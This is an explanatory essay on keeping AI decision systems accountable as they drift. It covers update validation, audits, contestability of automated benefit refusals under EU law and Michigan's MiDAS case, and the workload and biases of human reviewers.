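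*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the Fibresolve software made under an FDA plan. The software helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first in both sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease it detects) and specificity (the share of other patients it clears).

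Both versions assessed the same 300 patients. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, so the update passed. The first version remains as a fallback for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, who made up 29 of the 300.

The two versions disagreed on only about ten patients, too few to show that the second is better. The 10-point margin is also wide for a test that finds 41% of cases, since a fall to 31% would mean missing a quarter of the patients it now detects. The scans date from 2005 to 2018, so the comparison cannot detect drift since then. Staff of Imvaria, which makes Fibresolve, co-wrote the paper.

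Under the plan, the manufacturer compares each update with the version the FDA originally authorised, which is a feature worth copying. If each update were instead compared with the one before and allowed to be 2 points worse, five updates could lose 10 points without any of them failing.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Facchini recommends that every response identify the model name requested, the model that answered and a fingerprint of the system that ran it. Without this information, nobody can match an audit to a decision. This matters because a claimant may appeal after the version used to refuse her claim has been retired. But identifiers are not enough, since Claude Fable 5.1's results changed while its identifier stayed the same.

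A fixed test set can reveal changes that the identifiers don't show. The office could run the same 1,000 old letters through its rented model every week and compare the outputs. It would need to know how much the outputs normally vary, but not the correct answers. If two runs of the same model usually differ on 20 letters and this week's run differs from last week's on 60, the supplier has probably changed something.

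However, fixed test sets become less useful over time. After the reform, some of the stored answers are no longer correct, and staff have to mark those claims again. A set also loses value each time developers see the results, because they start to choose changes that happen to suit those cases.

In parallel running, the new version decides the same claims as the old one, but its decisions have no effect. This saves time when reviewers are scarce, because they only need to check the claims on which the versions disagree. Suppose the retrained benefits model disagrees with the old one on 480 claims in a week. Each claim is either granted or refused, so exactly one version is right about each of the 480. If reviewers find that the new version is right on 430 and the old one on 50, the new version makes 380 fewer errors. Random review puts the old version's errors at about 1,100 a week, so the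 new version makes about 720, an error rate of 7.2%.

Parallel running can't reveal faults that appear only when decisions take effect, such as a payment service that misreads the new version's output. A staged release limits the harm from such faults. The office might first give the new version 500 randomly chosen claims a week, which staff can check in full. If a fault makes it wrong on 20% of them, 100 people get a wrong decision in the first week, compared with 2,000 under a full release. But two claimants with identical circumstances may receive different answers in the same week, and a public office has to be able to justify that.

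### An acceptance rule that one update passed and another failed

An acceptance rule defines the result an update must achieve and is set before the test. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) applied such a rule to an AI agent that researches company accounts. They first ran the unchanged agent seven times on 18 questions. It met between 105 and 123 of 149 marking criteria in each run, and one run cost 17% less than the previous one.

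Optimisation software then used those 18 questions to develop two updates, one to cut costs and one to improve accuracy. The first mainly moved document reading to a cheaper model. The second added two paragraphs of instructions on how to interpret ambiguous terms, for example whether "interest" means gross or net.

Galeone and colleagues wrote down their criteria for success before testing either update on nine held-out questions. They would count a saving only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the updated agent's cost to the original's lay below 0.83, the lowest ratio they had seen between identical runs. They would count a gain in accuracy only if its whole interval lay above zero.

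| Update | On the 18 development questions | On the nine held-out questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 0.33 times the original cost | 0.34 times (interval 0.22 to 0.58) | Passed |
| Higher accuracy | 14 points more criteria met | 1.5 points more (interval −5.3 to +7.2) | Failed |

Without the rule, the 14-point gain would have looked like a success. The software had accepted the first of the two paragraphs after the score rose from 109 criteria to 116, but two of the seven identical runs had differed by the same amount, scoring 109 and 116. The benefits office's weekly counts are noisy too, so a new version with 25 errors in 500 claims may be no better than an old one with 30.

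The rule did not limit how much accuracy the cheaper agent could lose. The share of criteria it met was 3.7 points lower, with an interval from −8.9 to +1.1. Galeone and colleagues describe this as within noise, but the data are also compatible with a loss of almost nine points. The update would have passed with a 10-point margin like Fibresolve's but failed with a 5-point one.

The evidence is also narrow, covering one agent and nine questions. A language model marked the answers, and all the authors work for Alomana, the firm whose software proposed the updates. They used the held-out questions twice, once for each update, and then retired them.

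### Audits after events and audits by the calendar

In New York City, an employer that uses AI tools to choose whom to hire must have an outside auditor check them for bias. The city has enforced this rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023, and each audit counts as evidence for up to a year. By 1 June 2026, three of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025 were no longer available on the service used for the tests. If these models had been part of hiring tools, audits from that September would have remained valid for more than three months after the models became unavailable.

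The city's rules measure bias with an impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Facchini's figures for DeepSeek imply that the original model funded about 62% of founders with elite educations and 56% of other founders, a ratio of 0.89. Its successor funded about 91% and 57%, a ratio of 0.63. The city's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, not education, but a change of this size for a protected group would move the ratio from above 0.8 to below it well before the year was up.

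Facchini would require a new audit after any event that changes the model, such as a retirement notice, a redirect or a new fingerprint. This ties the audit to the model it describes, but it works only if somebody notices the event and admits that it matters. An employer with a favourable audit has little reason to look for changes that would invalidate it. Some provider changes have no announced date, and a change in the law or the applicants does not appear in the supplier's documentation. A fixed date is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to read the date on the audit.

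The two approaches work better together. The benefits office could require a new audit every year, and also after a reform, a retraining or a provider change, or when weekly random review finds 45 errors in 500 claims. It could require a short test after small changes and a full audit after large ones, since a full audit after every minor update would soon exhaust the staff.

Such a policy works only if the office has time to act on the event. With three months' notice, it can audit the successor before switching. A redirect like Google's takes effect without that delay, so the office must either run an unaudited model or stop using it. Facchini reads the EU's AI Act as setting no notice period for such changes, even when the model is part of a high-risk system.

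## Contestability: challenging a decision and getting it corrected

An audit can show that the benefits model wrongly refuses 240 people a week, but it doesn't correct those refusals. The mother in the earlier example has €14,000 in savings, which is above the old ceiling of €12,000 but below the new one of €16,000. She needs somebody to review her claim and change the decision.

An explanation would tell the mother that the office refused her because of her savings, but it would not change the refusal. Schmude (2025) likewise distinguishes explainability, which helps people understand a system, from contestability, which lets them challenge and appeal its decisions. An operator's override could change the refusal, but only if a caseworker happened to notice it. When the mother contests the decision, she takes the initiative and the office has to answer her.

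Contesting also differs from recourse, which means telling people what to change about themselves to get a different result. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) point out that recourse assumes the decision is correct, whereas contesting starts from the suspicion that it is wrong. After the reform, a recourse tool built on the benefits model would advise the mother to get rid of €2,000 of savings to satisfy a ceiling the legislature has repealed.

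### Who challenges the system, and when

Some early work relied on expert users to challenge decisions. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes a system by Hirsch and colleagues that evaluates how psychotherapists deliver therapy. The therapists are both its expert users and the people it evaluates. Hirsch and colleagues recommend testing to improve accuracy, training for users, and monitoring for systemic faults. They also want every result to be traceable and to come with an explanation and a confidence score.

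Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan, in *Shaping Our Tools*, make a similar case for lawyers who use predictive coding, software that helps find relevant documents in a lawsuit. They want professionals to question the tool as they use it and depend less on costly legal remedies afterwards. They add that a learned model may give different answers about the same person at different times, which makes the model harder to question. Their approach suits people who know the field and use the software every day better than it suits a benefits claimant, who encounters the model only once, through a letter.

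Almada, whose work Lyons and colleagues also discuss, wants human intervention planned from the start. A representative sample of the people affected would help design the system, so that fewer decisions need challenging later. In the benefits office, such a group might well have asked before launch what would happen when the savings ceiling changed, but it probably would not have foreseen that the legislature would start counting a partner's earnings.

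Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, work with a broader framework of five system features and six development practices. The features are:

- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over decisions
- explanations
- a way to request human review
- tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system

The practices are:

- safeguards set before development
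- open argument with the people affected about how to build the model
- quality checks during development
- quality checks after release
- measures to reduce risk, such as training users
- oversight by third parties

Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that the framework rests mostly on theoretical work and that nobody has validated it. They showed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI a film of an imagined contestable parking-control car and interviewed them. The interviews suggested that participants who represent the city are hard to find, that new channels for dispute have to fit existing democratic ones, and that cities need more capacity to run such systems.

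Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to a draft Australian ethics framework to learn what organisations expect of an appeal after a decision. The framework made contestability a separate principle. Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but they agreed that it protects individuals and expected the same processes as for challenging a human decision. Most respondents were academics or companies, so the study offers little evidence of what people on benefits want.

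*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most technical account. It describes contesting as a formal exchange of arguments, in which the challenger may be a person or another program. The system needs ways to explain its results and correct itself, the challenger needs a way to produce grounds for the challenge, and the two need a way to interact. For example, a model might refuse a loan because the applicant took a career break. She replies that her employer encouraged her to take the break for training, and the system adds an exception to its rule.

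This is a position paper, and its last step is the weakest for a public office. If an argument can change the model's rule without an official's approval, a bad but persuasive argument can change it. Alfrink and colleagues report Sarra's view that contesting requires a real exchange between the person affected and the people in control. A program that answers the mother's arguments fluently but cannot be held to account for its answer would not provide that exchange.

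These accounts are mostly compatible, and the earlier interventions can reduce the number of wrong decisions. But the benefits office still needs the appeal, because it's the only intervention that begins with the mother's own claim.

### What a claimant can dispute

The mother's objection concerns the rule. Other claimants will have different objections, which call for different evidence and often for someone more senior.

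| In dispute | Example | Useful evidence | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data | The scanner read savings of €14,000 as €41,000 | A bank statement | A caseworker |
| The model's inference | The model took a second name on the gas bill to mean that the claimant has a partner | A tenancy agreement | A caseworker |
| The rule | The model applied the old savings ceiling | The regulations in force that day | The official responsible for the model |
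| The use of a model at all | A refusal this serious requires a person's judgement | The law on automated decisions | A court or the legislature |

An appeals form with the single question "Which of your details are incorrect?" covers only the first row. The mother has nothing to write on it because all her details are correct.

Leofante and colleagues similarly distinguish between challenging an output, the reasoning behind it, and the model as a whole. They argue that a person can challenge an output just by objecting to it, but needs an explanation to challenge the reasoning or the model. The mother could say she ought to qualify even if she didn't know why the office refused her, but she could object to the ceiling only if she knew the model had used it.

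### Evidence that a decision is wrong

Much of the software for explaining models works by varying the input. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change that would have reversed the decision. LIME, another widely used method, estimates whether each fact pushed the result up or down in similar cases. If LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely, an applicant might think she has grounds to overturn her refusal, because that contradicts common sense.

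Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict of this kind shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases, so the applicant's refusal may still be right. Likewise, if two nearly identical applicants get opposite answers, the mistake may be the approval. Freiesleben and colleagues instead propose three kinds of evidence that can justify, by the organisation's own standards, reversing a decision.

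One is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, so the office could train 20 models that are equally accurate overall but differ about one claimant. Suppose 13 refuse her and 7 grant her claim. If refusal is what her recorded facts call for, 7 of the models are wrong about her, and if a grant is, 13 are. In general,

probability that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares

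which here is 35%. Unless the office has a good reason to prefer the model it happened to pick, that is a strong argument for a second look.

A claimant can also challenge a decision because it was based on incorrect data. She has to prove the correct value and show that the model would have decided differently with it. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her test this by trying a limited number of alternative inputs, although such disclosure also helps people who want to game the model.

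A claimant can also challenge a decision with evidence that the model never considered. The benefits form doesn't record whether a claimant's partner has moved out, so a refusal that follows from the recorded facts can still be wrong. The office therefore has to accept evidence that the form doesn't ask for, such as a tenancy agreement.

Drift weakens the first two kinds of evidence. All 20 models would refuse the mother under the old savings ceiling, and their agreement would make the refusal look sound. The theorem about incorrect data assumes that the model decides correctly once it has the true facts, but this assumption no longer holds after the reform.

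A counterfactual explanation does help her. If the office tells her that €12,000 would have qualified, she can compare that figure with the €16,000 in the regulations, which apply directly to her claim. Loan applicants usually have only rules of thumb to check an explanation against.

### One refused claim from letter to payment

The office posts the refusal on 9 April. The letter has to reach the mother, and in it the office has to tell her that it has decided, that a model made the decision and how she can challenge it. If the office only updates an online account she never opens, she will keep waiting for an answer. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that American states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain the decisions adequately or tell people how to appeal.

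The letter must also give reasons she can use. If it says only "You do not meet the conditions", she might spend her appeal arguing about her income, which was never the problem. "Your savings of €14,000 exceed the limit of €12,000" identifies the mistake. She also needs to see her form as the office received it, the figures the model used and the version of the rules it applied. Without this evidence, a claimant whose savings the scanner misread would lose her appeal by arguing about the limit.

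Her appeal then goes to a reviewer, who must have the current regulations and the power to change the result. A reviewer who may only check that the figures match the form will confirm the refusal, since they do match. One who runs the claim through the model again will get the same refusal with the same 99% confidence. (A reviewer with full powers may still defer to the model.)

The claimant and the office both need deadlines. The claimant's must give her enough time to find help and collect documents. If the office has no deadline, her appeal can remain undecided while she falls behind on her rent.

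If the claimant wins, the remedy is payment backdated to when she became entitled, and correction of anything that followed from the refusal. If the reviewer only cancels the refusal and returns the claim to the model, the result will be another refusal.

An appeal can fail at any of these points even when the others work well. If notice, reasons, evidence, reviewer, deadlines and remedy each work for 90% of people, and failures are independent, only 53% (0.9⁶) of wrongly refused people who try to appeal will get their money.

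Alfrink and colleagues describe Amsterdam's system for issuing parking fines, which has several of these parts. Cars with cameras read number plates, and software checks the plates against a national register. Before the city issues a fine, a person examines four photographs to check the plate and look for exceptional circumstances, such as a driver unloading. If there is doubt, an inspector visits the scene. The owner has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs, and an outside service will object on the owner's behalf for free. Parking fines are a relatively easy case because anyone can assess a photograph of a car at the kerb.

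### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared records from claimants and employers, and applied rules written by people rather than a learned model. Until August 2015, it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The agency later re-examined 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 20,965 (93%) were wrong.

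In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarized the claimants' allegations, which had not yet been proved. When records conflicted, MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire that did not explain the suspicion, often to an online account the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS found fraud, and the agency could demand penalties of up to four times the benefits. Some people learned of the finding only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the 30 days to appeal had passed.

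Many people therefore could not use the appeal that Michigan law provided, because the notice, the reasons and the deadline were all inadequate. The remedy was also slow. The state's supreme court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in July 2022 that claimants could seek damages under the state constitution, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October, nine years after MiDAS began.

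None of this required machine learning or drift. With a learned model, the agency might also have been unable to state the reason for a finding, even if it had wanted to.

### The right to contest in European law

In the European Union, the main right to contest an automated decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The benefits model refuses claims without a caseworker's involvement, so the article covers its refusals.

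Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has explicitly consented. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A public benefits office would normally rely on a law that authorises its model, and that law must itself provide suitable safeguards. One of the GDPR's recitals, which guide the interpretation of its articles, adds that safeguards should in every case include an explanation and the right to challenge the decision.

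The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has made it harder for an office to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign each refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the weighting secret and argued that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU (2023) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants credit. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse.

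The German court had also pointed out that applicants would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not owe them an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling closes that gap. The same reasoning would probably apply to a fraud score that a supplier sends to the benefits office and that caseworkers nearly always follow.

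In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. Information she obtained from the assessment company suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. It said the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it.

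Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law may not impose a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

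The counterfactual the Court suggests would be the right explanation for the mother. Freiesleben and colleagues go further, saying that the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all three kinds of evidence. The judgment supports part of this, but it does not require an organisation to train alternative models and report how they disagree.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as the benefits model. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where other EU law does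 not already provide it. Claimants may have to wait until December 2027 to use it, when the postponed high-risk rules start.

Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed. Article 22 of the GDPR does provide a right to contest a decision, but it does not specify who must review the decision, how quickly, or what a successful challenger receives. Those details have to come from national law and the organisation's own procedures.

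### Which day's rules and which model

Appeals take time, and under drift the rules or the model may change before a reviewer reaches the claim. Suppose the mother appeals against her April refusal and the legislature lowers the ceiling again in October, to €13,000. If the reviewer reaches her case in November and applies the rules then in force, she loses money she was entitled to from April to October. Likewise, someone with the same savings whom the office rightly refused in February shouldn't win arrears for that month just because the reform later raised the ceiling.

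A reviewer can avoid both mistakes by treating the rules, the facts and the model separately.

| What the reviewer considers | Which date should count |
|---|---|
| The rules | The period the claim covers, unless the legislature made a change retroactive |
| The facts | The same period, even if the evidence arrives later |
| The meaning of an unclear rule | Today's reading, if a court has since settled it |
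| The original model | Kept only to find out why it erred and whom else it affected |
| The current model | At most a second opinion, and only if it can apply the earlier rules |

The outcome should not depend on either version of the model. If the office runs the February claim through a retrained version, it may grant the claim under a rule that did not yet exist, and running the April claim through the original repeats the error.

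This works because benefit rules are written down. A lender's model estimates who will repay, and no regulation gives the right answer for a particular applicant. If the lender refuses an applicant in March and its new model would accept her in May, either version may have been wrong about her, or both may have made reasonable estimates from the data they had. She could fairly ask the lender to reconsider her with the better model, but that would not prove the refusal was a mistake.

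Updating a model also makes its decisions harder to explain. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem "update opacity". Users may be unable to understand why the same input now produces a different output (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026, *Update Opacity*). For example, if two sisters make identical claims, the office might refuse one in March and grant the other in May. It should be able to tell them whether the law, their data or the model changed, because only a change in the law would justify treating them differently.

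Delacroix (2022), in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, argues that people must be able to contest a system's outputs both today and in five years' time. Interpreting a system takes both an interpretable system and a person capable of interpreting it, and social change can affect either. What a model learned from one year's cases may be useless for the next year's, even if people can still interpret it. Legal and ethical practices also depend on people continually arguing about what their values require, and their ability to do this can weaken if they don't use it.

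In the benefits office, the word "partner" could become such a case. The model learned what the word means from past decisions, and each retraining on its own grants and refusals would reinforce that meaning. If ways of living together change, appeals are one of the few times anyone asks whether the old meaning is still right. After five years, though, few staff may remember deciding such claims themselves, and claimants who have only known the model's answer may not think to object.

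Decisions have to become final at some point, because documents go missing, other people rely on the result, and an office that could never close a claim would do little else. Delacroix's argument is compatible with this, since it doesn't require every individual appeal to stay open for five years. An office could keep a six-week deadline for ordinary appeals and still reopen old decisions when it discovers a fault that affected many people. To do that, it would have to keep its records for much longer than six weeks.

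### When one appeal should reopen others

If the mother wins, the reviewer has learned that the model wrongly refused other parents in her position too. Suppose the reviewer decides her appeal ten weeks after the reform, when the model has already refused 1,400 eligible parents because of their savings. If one in ten of them appeals, 140 will get their money and 1,260 will not, even though the office now knows why it refused them.

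The cause of the error should determine whether the office reopens other cases. A wrong rule affects every claim the model applied it to, so the office should search its records for parents with savings between €12,000 and €16,000 whom it has refused since the reform, and reopen their claims without waiting for appeals. Staff would need nearly three weeks to check 1,400 claims at their usual pace, but most claims will need only a brief look at the other conditions. A data error affects claims that came through the same scanner or feed in the same period. If a claimant wins because of a tenancy agreement that nobody had asked for, the decision may concern only her, but several such appeals suggest that the form needs another question.

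Often the reviewer won't know how many claims an error affects, but the office can check a random sample of similar claims. If it checks 50 and finds none wrong, it can be 95% confident that the error affects less than about 6% of them. If it finds five wrong, it has good reason to check all the similar claims.

A search of the records could also reveal people the model still pays even though the reform made them ineligible. The office should stop future payments to them, but it has reason not to reclaim past ones, because people would be discouraged from appealing if appeals regularly left other claimants in debt.

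In the slides *Ensemble Contestability*, Delacroix argues for encouraging collective as well as individual contestation over time. Leofante and colleagues report that Lyons and colleagues also raise the possibility of group challenges. Such challenges matter most when no single person can see the fault. A farm worker may put a refusal down to bad luck, while an advice centre with 40 similar letters can see that the office is misreading yearly incomes. Publishing anonymised appeal decisions would help other claimants and their advisers recognise the same mistake.

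### Appeals as a drift signal

Alfrink and colleagues describe contestability as a way of "leveraging conflict for continuous system improvement". Appeals can reveal the eligibility reform because claimants compare the decision with something outside the model. Monitors of the model's inputs and confidence cannot detect the reform. But the office has to count the right thing. Suppose 10% of wrongly refused people appeal, and 2% of rightly refused people do.

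| Each week | At launch | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 100 | 240 |
| Appeals from wrongly refused people | 10 | 24 |
| Rightful refusals | 1,900 | 1,760 |
| Appeals from rightly refused people | 38 | about 35 |
| All appeals | 48 | about 59 |

Total appeals rise by less than a quarter, while justified appeals more than double. Suppose the office sets an alarm on each weekly count so that chance alone would trigger it in fewer than one week in 100. The alarm thresholds would then be 66 total appeals and 19 justified ones. After the reform, the alarm on total appeals would go off in about one week in five, and the alarm on justified appeals in nearly nine weeks in ten.

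The second alarm depends on reviewers recognising justified appeals. If they apply the old ceiling or defer to the model, the number of successful appeals will hardly change. The alarm also comes late, because people need time to appeal and the office needs time to decide. If these steps take three and four weeks on average, successful appeals will rise about seven weeks after the reform, when the model has already made some 980 additional wrongful refusals. The office could shorten the delay by recording the grounds of each appeal on arrival. A dozen letters in one week mentioning the new savings ceiling would be worth investigating even before the office had decided any appeals.

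The count depends on people's willingness to appeal as well as on the model. Suppose the office closes its telephone helpline at the time of the reform, and the share of wrongly refused people who appeal falls from 10% to 4%. Justified appeals then come to 9.6 a week, about the same as at launch, although wrongful refusals have more than doubled. An advertising campaign by a claimants' union could raise the count and trigger an alarm even if wrongful refusals had not increased.

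Wrongful approvals never appear in the count, because nobody appeals against a decision to pay them. These errors make up most of the model's mistakes, before and after the reform. A model that granted nearly everything would produce almost no appeals, so if the office retrained its model to reduce appeals, it would push the model in that direction.

Appeals also underrepresent the people least able to make them. Suppose that 100 of the seasonal farm workers are wrongly refused each week, and that only 1% of them appeal because most have moved to another farm before the letter arrives. The office would receive one justified appeal a week from them, instead of the ten it would receive at the usual rate. People who are ill, cannot read the language of the letter or fear the authorities are probably underrepresented too.

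The office can measure this gap by checking a random sample of refusals. If farm workers made 20% of the wrongly refused claims it finds but only 2% of the successful appeals, the office knows that its appeals process is not reaching them. It could then telephone refused farm workers, or let an advice centre appeal on their behalf.

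## The people who stop, review and check

The same few caseworkers are responsible for stopping the benefits model, deciding appeals, checking random samples and telephoning farm workers. Interruptibility, contestability and auditability all depend on these people noticing a problem, understanding it, and having the time and authority to deal with it. They also depend on action not damaging anyone's career. If one of these conditions isn't met, an office can have a working switch, a good appeals form and a complete log without anyone using them.

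### What oversight demands

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. To monitor the system, they need the relevant information and must detect and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, permission and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances.

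After the eligibility reform, a reviewer who sees only a claim and the model's 99% confidence cannot tell that the savings ceiling has changed. Suppose the office has ten reviewers, who each check 50 random claims a week. A reviewer who knows the new rules and recognises every error would find about 3 errors a week before the reform and 5 or 6 after it. That rise is too small for one person to notice, so somebody has to add up all ten reviewers' results. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, from real-time oversight of single outputs and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

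A signal can also reach people who misread it, as happened at OpenAI in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

A manager can penalize reviewers for intervening without meaning to. Suppose that confirming one of the model's doubtful decisions takes half an hour and overriding it takes an hour and a half, because the reviewer must write down her reasons. At launch, 30% of the doubtful decisions are wrong, so a careful reviewer overrides 15 of her 50 and needs 40 hours. A colleague who confirms all 50 needs 25. If the manager counts only completed claims, the colleague looks like the better worker. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists several things a reviewer needs, including a clear role, training on cases known to be wrong, and authority to override without harming her career.

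### A queue that outgrows the staff

At launch, the model abstains on 500 claims a week, all from self-employed people, and staff can review 500 a week. Then employers turn more of their staff into contractors, until 7,200 of the 10,000 weekly claims come from the self-employed. The model still abstains on a quarter of self-employed claims, which is now 1,800 a week. Staff decide 500 and the other 1,300 join a queue, so the backlog after four weeks is 4 × 1,300 = 5,200 claims. A claim that joins the queue then will wait more than ten weeks.

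Abstaining on the 1,800 claims is justified, since the model would get 540 of them wrong. It also makes 580 errors on the 8,200 claims it still decides, an error rate of 7.1%. The table compares four responses, assuming that staff always decide correctly.

| Response | Wrong decisions a week | Backlog after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 580 | 5,200 |
| Add 26 trained reviewers | 580 | 0 |
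| Make the model abstain only on the 500 most doubtful claims | 920 | 0 |
| Review the claims with the greatest possible harm first | 580 | 5,200, none of them urgent |
| Extend existing awards for three months without a renewal claim | 548 | 2,320 |

Adding staff deals with every claim and causes no extra errors. But if recruitment and training take eight weeks, the backlog will be 10,400 by the time the new reviewers start.

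Raising the level of doubt at which the model abstains takes effect at once. Suppose the model would have got 200 of the 500 most doubtful claims wrong. It then makes the remaining 340 errors, and its error rate rises to 9.7%. This is just within the office's risk limit of 10%, so a manager could clear the queue this way without breaching the limit.

Ranking claims by harm changes who waits for a decision. If 300 of the 1,800 claims come from people who cannot pay this month's rent, staff can decide all of those in the same week and use the remaining 200 places for everyone else. Staff should rank claims by the harm of an error as well as its probability, so that a claim with a 20% chance of wrongly refusing someone's rent comes before one with a 45% chance of a mistake over a small heating supplement. The office also needs a maximum wait, or staff will never reach the lowest-ranked claims.

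The last row assumes that 40% of claims are renewals and that 5% of the people whose awards the office extends no longer qualify. The model then makes 348 errors on the remaining claims, and the extensions add 200 wrongful payments. The renewals also return to the queue three months later. Making it harder to apply would shorten the queue too, but it would harm the people it deterred from applying.

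Repairing the model does not clear the backlog. If abstentions fall back to 500 a week, reviewing new claims takes all the staff's time and the 5,200 old ones remain unreviewed. Clearing them in half a year would take four more reviewers.

An office can also start rushing its reviews without anyone deciding to. Ten people working 40 hours a week would have about 13 minutes for each of 1,800 claims, less than half the time a proper confirmation takes. The backlog would disappear from the office's figures, but caseworkers would sign off on many of the model's errors.

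### When review makes decisions better or worse

Reviewers also make mistakes. Let p be the share of the model's decisions that are wrong among those a reviewer sees, h the share of wrong decisions she corrects and f the share of right decisions she spoils. Her review reduces errors only if

p × h > (1 − p) × f

Suppose staff correct 70% of wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 5% of right ones. Review then reduces errors only if more than 6.7% of the decisions are wrong. Among 500 random claims at launch, staff would correct 21 errors and introduce 23 or 24. After the reform, they would correct 38 or 39 and introduce about 22. Among the 500 doubtful claims at launch, they would correct 105 and introduce 17 or 18. Random checks are still needed to measure the error rate, but a second reviewer should confirm any reversal they lead to. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services,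 similarly notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test the reviewers.

The standard summary of older experiments is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was better alone and improve it when the person was. The AI systems are now dated, but the pattern still matters because drift can change which of the two is better. A caseworker who has read the new regulations is better than the model on the 500 claims a week that the reform affects, even if she was worse on the same kind of claim a month earlier.

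*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, reports that judges often override recommendations and that a subset of them outperform the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that 90% of judges who overrode the algorithm in bail decisions did worse than it would have, and 10% did better. An office that lets everyone override equally would therefore benefit from finding out who overrides well.

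### When the advice gets worse during the task

Most experiments keep the AI's accuracy fixed, but Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed one in which it changed. A hundred people chose chess moves in 30 rounds, each time making a first choice, seeing the AI's advice and then deciding. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for 20 rounds and 20% of the time afterwards. That group's share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% in the first five rounds after the change and recovered only to 33% in the last five. Their first choices showed no comparable fall, which indicates that their final moves got worse because they followed the advice. They would have scored close to 21% by always following it. Of the 48 players whose starting score was high enough to assess recovery, only 4 got back to 90% of that score.

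The drop in the chess experiment was far larger than most drift causes. A fall of five points, like the benefits model's, would do less damage but be much harder to notice. The players also had only a few minutes to learn, while caseworkers have months to get used to a model that is nearly always right.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little scrutiny. Liu measured it in two experiments from 2025. Each participant made 24 judgements, and the AI gave wrong advice on five of them.

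| | Art, 244 non-experts | Skin conditions, 223 people with 15.5 years' average experience |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing the wrong advice | 51% | 51% |
| Right after seeing it | 34% | 44% |
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong answer when the advice was right | 31% | 10% |

The experienced group resisted bad advice better but also ignored most of the good advice that would have corrected them. The two groups did different tasks, so the difference may not be due to experience. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls switching to a wrong AI answer over-reliance and failing to switch to a right one under-reliance. In the art experiment, the people who did best when the advice was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

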